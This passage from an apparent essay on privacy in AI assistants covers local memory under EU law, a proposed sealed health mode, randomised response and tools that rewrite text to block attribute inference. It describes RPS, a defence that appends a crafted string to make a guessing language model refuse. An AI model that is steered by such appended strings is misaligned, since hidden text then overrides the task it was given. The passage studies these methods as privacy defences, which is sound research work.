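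Local storage protects users less well from people who can get hold of the phone, such as a partner, parent or police officer. A teenager hiding their sexuality from their parents may have more to fear from a note on a shared tablet than from one on a remote server.

European law may also discourage local storage. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Memory as cookies?*, argue that AI memory on a device falls under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the rule behind cookie banners. The article requires consent to store information on someone's device or read it back, unless this is strictly necessary for a service they have explicitly requested. Software stores AI memory on the user's device and later retrieves it, for purposes similar to those of cookies, such as recognizing users and personalizing a service.

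This reading is plausible, because the rule protects the device whether or not the information is sensitive. Zhang and Zhu worry that it could make local memory legally more burdensome than memory on a company's servers, which would give companies a reason to choose the less private design. The added burden may be smaller than this suggests, because a user who turns memory on has arguably requested the service, and a company that handles their health data usually needs explicit consent under the GDPR anyway. Zhang and Zhu suggest that the Digital Omnibus should clarify that its proposed exception for requested services can cover AI memory.

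### A separate mode for health

Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for people who want a chatbot to remember their health information. This clearly labelled part of the chatbot would be used only for health and wellbeing. With the user's permission, it could keep a profile of their conditions, medicines and allergies, which they could view and delete at any time. The company could not use the profile for advertising, model training or ordinary chats. Employees could open a conversation only in exceptional cases that meet set criteria, never for random review, and each access would be recorded.

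Temporary chats can't do this because they forget everything. Sealed Mode would rely on technical barriers as well as promises. Christakis cites Apple's system and WhatsApp's Private Processing as evidence that such barriers can work for large numbers of users. Private Processing runs AI features on messages in hardware that WhatsApp itself can't look into. However, Apple's system doesn't keep the data, whereas Sealed Mode would store a health profile, which is harder to protect.

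The separation would also make the profile less useful. If someone recorded a nut allergy in Sealed Mode and then asked the ordinary assistant to order baklava, the assistant wouldn't know about the allergy. The user could share that one fact with the assistant, but this would create a second copy outside the sealed area. Sealed Mode is still a proposal, and Christakis leaves open its exact design and who would check that companies kept their promises.

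### Randomised response

A company may need only group-level information about its users, such as how many have a condition. Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects, lets the company estimate that number without a reliable record of anyone's answer.

Suppose a user's phone sends the true answer with probability 0.75 and the opposite answer with probability 0.25. If 50 of 1,000 users (5%) have the condition, on average 37.5 of them will send "yes", along with 237.5 of the other 950. Only about 14% of these 275 "yes" answers are true, so anyone on a leaked list of them could plausibly deny having the condition.

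The company can still estimate the total. If λ is the share of "yes" answers and π is the share of users with the condition, then

λ = 0.75π + 0.25(1 − π), so π = (λ − 0.25) / 0.5

When 27.5% of answers are "yes", the estimate of π is 5%. With only 1,000 users, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, so the estimate is almost useless. With 100,000 users, the margin falls to about half a point. To get the same precision as it would from truthful answers, the company needs roughly 17 times as many people.

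One person's answer is a poor guide to how an assistant should treat them. In the sleeping-pill example, refusing everyone who answered "yes" would do 8,125 units more harm than good. Explaining the danger without giving the dose would have a net benefit of 1,375 units, compared with 3,050 for the detector, and would needlessly give about 237 people a worse answer.

More accurate answers would help the assistant but remove the protection. If phones sent the true answer 99% of the time, about 84% of "yes" answers would be true, and a thief would learn as much from them as the assistant did. Even at 75%, a "yes" raises the chance that someone has the attribute from 5% to 14%, which might be enough for a persecutor who doesn't care about mistakes. A phone should also randomize its answer only once and reuse it, because anyone who collected many newly randomized answers from the same user could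 work out the truth.

### Tools that rewrite messages or block inference

Users can also remove personal details before they send a message. Dash and colleagues, who audited ChatGPT's memories, built Attribution Shield, a tool that predicts what ChatGPT might remember from a message and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it would suggest replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with a general question about strategies for quitting.

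The researchers tested two versions of the tool on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged the rewritten message more private than the original 94.4% of the time for one version and every time for the other. GPT-4o only had to pick the message that revealed less about the user, though the researchers describe the result as preventing attribution. The test didn't show whether ChatGPT would still save a memory. A reader might also well guess that someone who asks how to quit cannabis uses it.

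Two of the researchers judged that 87% to 91% of the rewritten messages kept their usefulness. The remaining 9% to 13% could matter a great deal for safety. In one of the paper's examples, a woman describes her symptoms and a high blood-sugar test, and one version of the tool reduces her message to little more than a question about whether the user could have diabetes. The tool also uses models with 20 to 32 billion parameters, which are too large for most phones. Running it on another company's server would give that company the original message.

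*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for text that people post online. One part, TRACE, identifies the words a model relies on most when it guesses an attribute, has a model explain its guess step by step, and rewrites the text to remove the clues. The other, RPS, appends a string that makes the guessing model refuse to answer. Together, they cut open models' guessing accuracy from around 50% to below 5%.

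RPS needs access to the probabilities a model gives to each possible word, so it can't tailor a string to a closed model such as GPT-4o. Some strings also worked on related open models. However, an attacker who noticed an odd string at the end of a post could delete it. Rewriting alone lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro from about 70% to between 24% and 42%.

Rewriting hides some attributes much better than others. In a test with Llama 2 13B, it cut the accuracy of guesses about location from 74% to 7%, but accuracy fell only from 79% to 53% for gender and from 51% to 41% for income. An attribute with few possible values is easy to guess even when most of the clues are gone. Yan and colleagues didn't test health, religion or sexuality, but sexuality also has few common values and might be just as hard to hide.

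### Where less data fails

Someone in crisis is unlikely to open a settings page, and may have turned the filters down months earlier to write a novel. If they tell the assistant they want to die tonight, it can apply the safety floor without a profile. But if they said so in another chat last night and ask only about zolpidem today, the assistant needs something like OpenAI's safety summaries to notice the danger.

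A user could prepare for a crisis while they are well, for instance by telling the assistant never to give them overdose information and to show them a friend's phone number if they ask for it. The assistant could wait a day before letting anyone remove the instruction. Although the instruction would be a stated preference, it would reveal almost as much as a diagnosis to anyone who read it.

Ordinary settings can also reveal an identity, especially in combination. Suppose 2% of an assistant's users are Muslim, and 60% of them choose "no pork" for recipes, compared with 3% of other users. Then only 29% of the people with this setting are Muslim. Now suppose 60% of Muslim users and 0.1% of others hide pictures of the Prophet Muhammad. If the two choices are independent within each group, 99.6% of the people with both settings are Muslim, so the company has a list of Muslim users without asking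 about religion. Keeping the settings on users' phones would avoid creating that list.

An assistant can't judge some medical dangers without knowing the person's condition. It can often avoid asking by giving everyone conditional advice, as a medicine leaflet does, such as a warning not to take a painkiller if they take blood thinners or have kidney disease. But people skip long lists of warnings, and the models trained on MedGuardBench needed the patient's profile to avoid false alarms.

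The assistant could instead show a short list of conditions and ask whether any of them applies, without asking which. A "yes" would be enough to send the user to a pharmacist, but not to work out a dose, which for some medicines depends on how well the patient's kidneys work. To work out those doses, the assistant has to know about the kidney disease, at least until it has answered.
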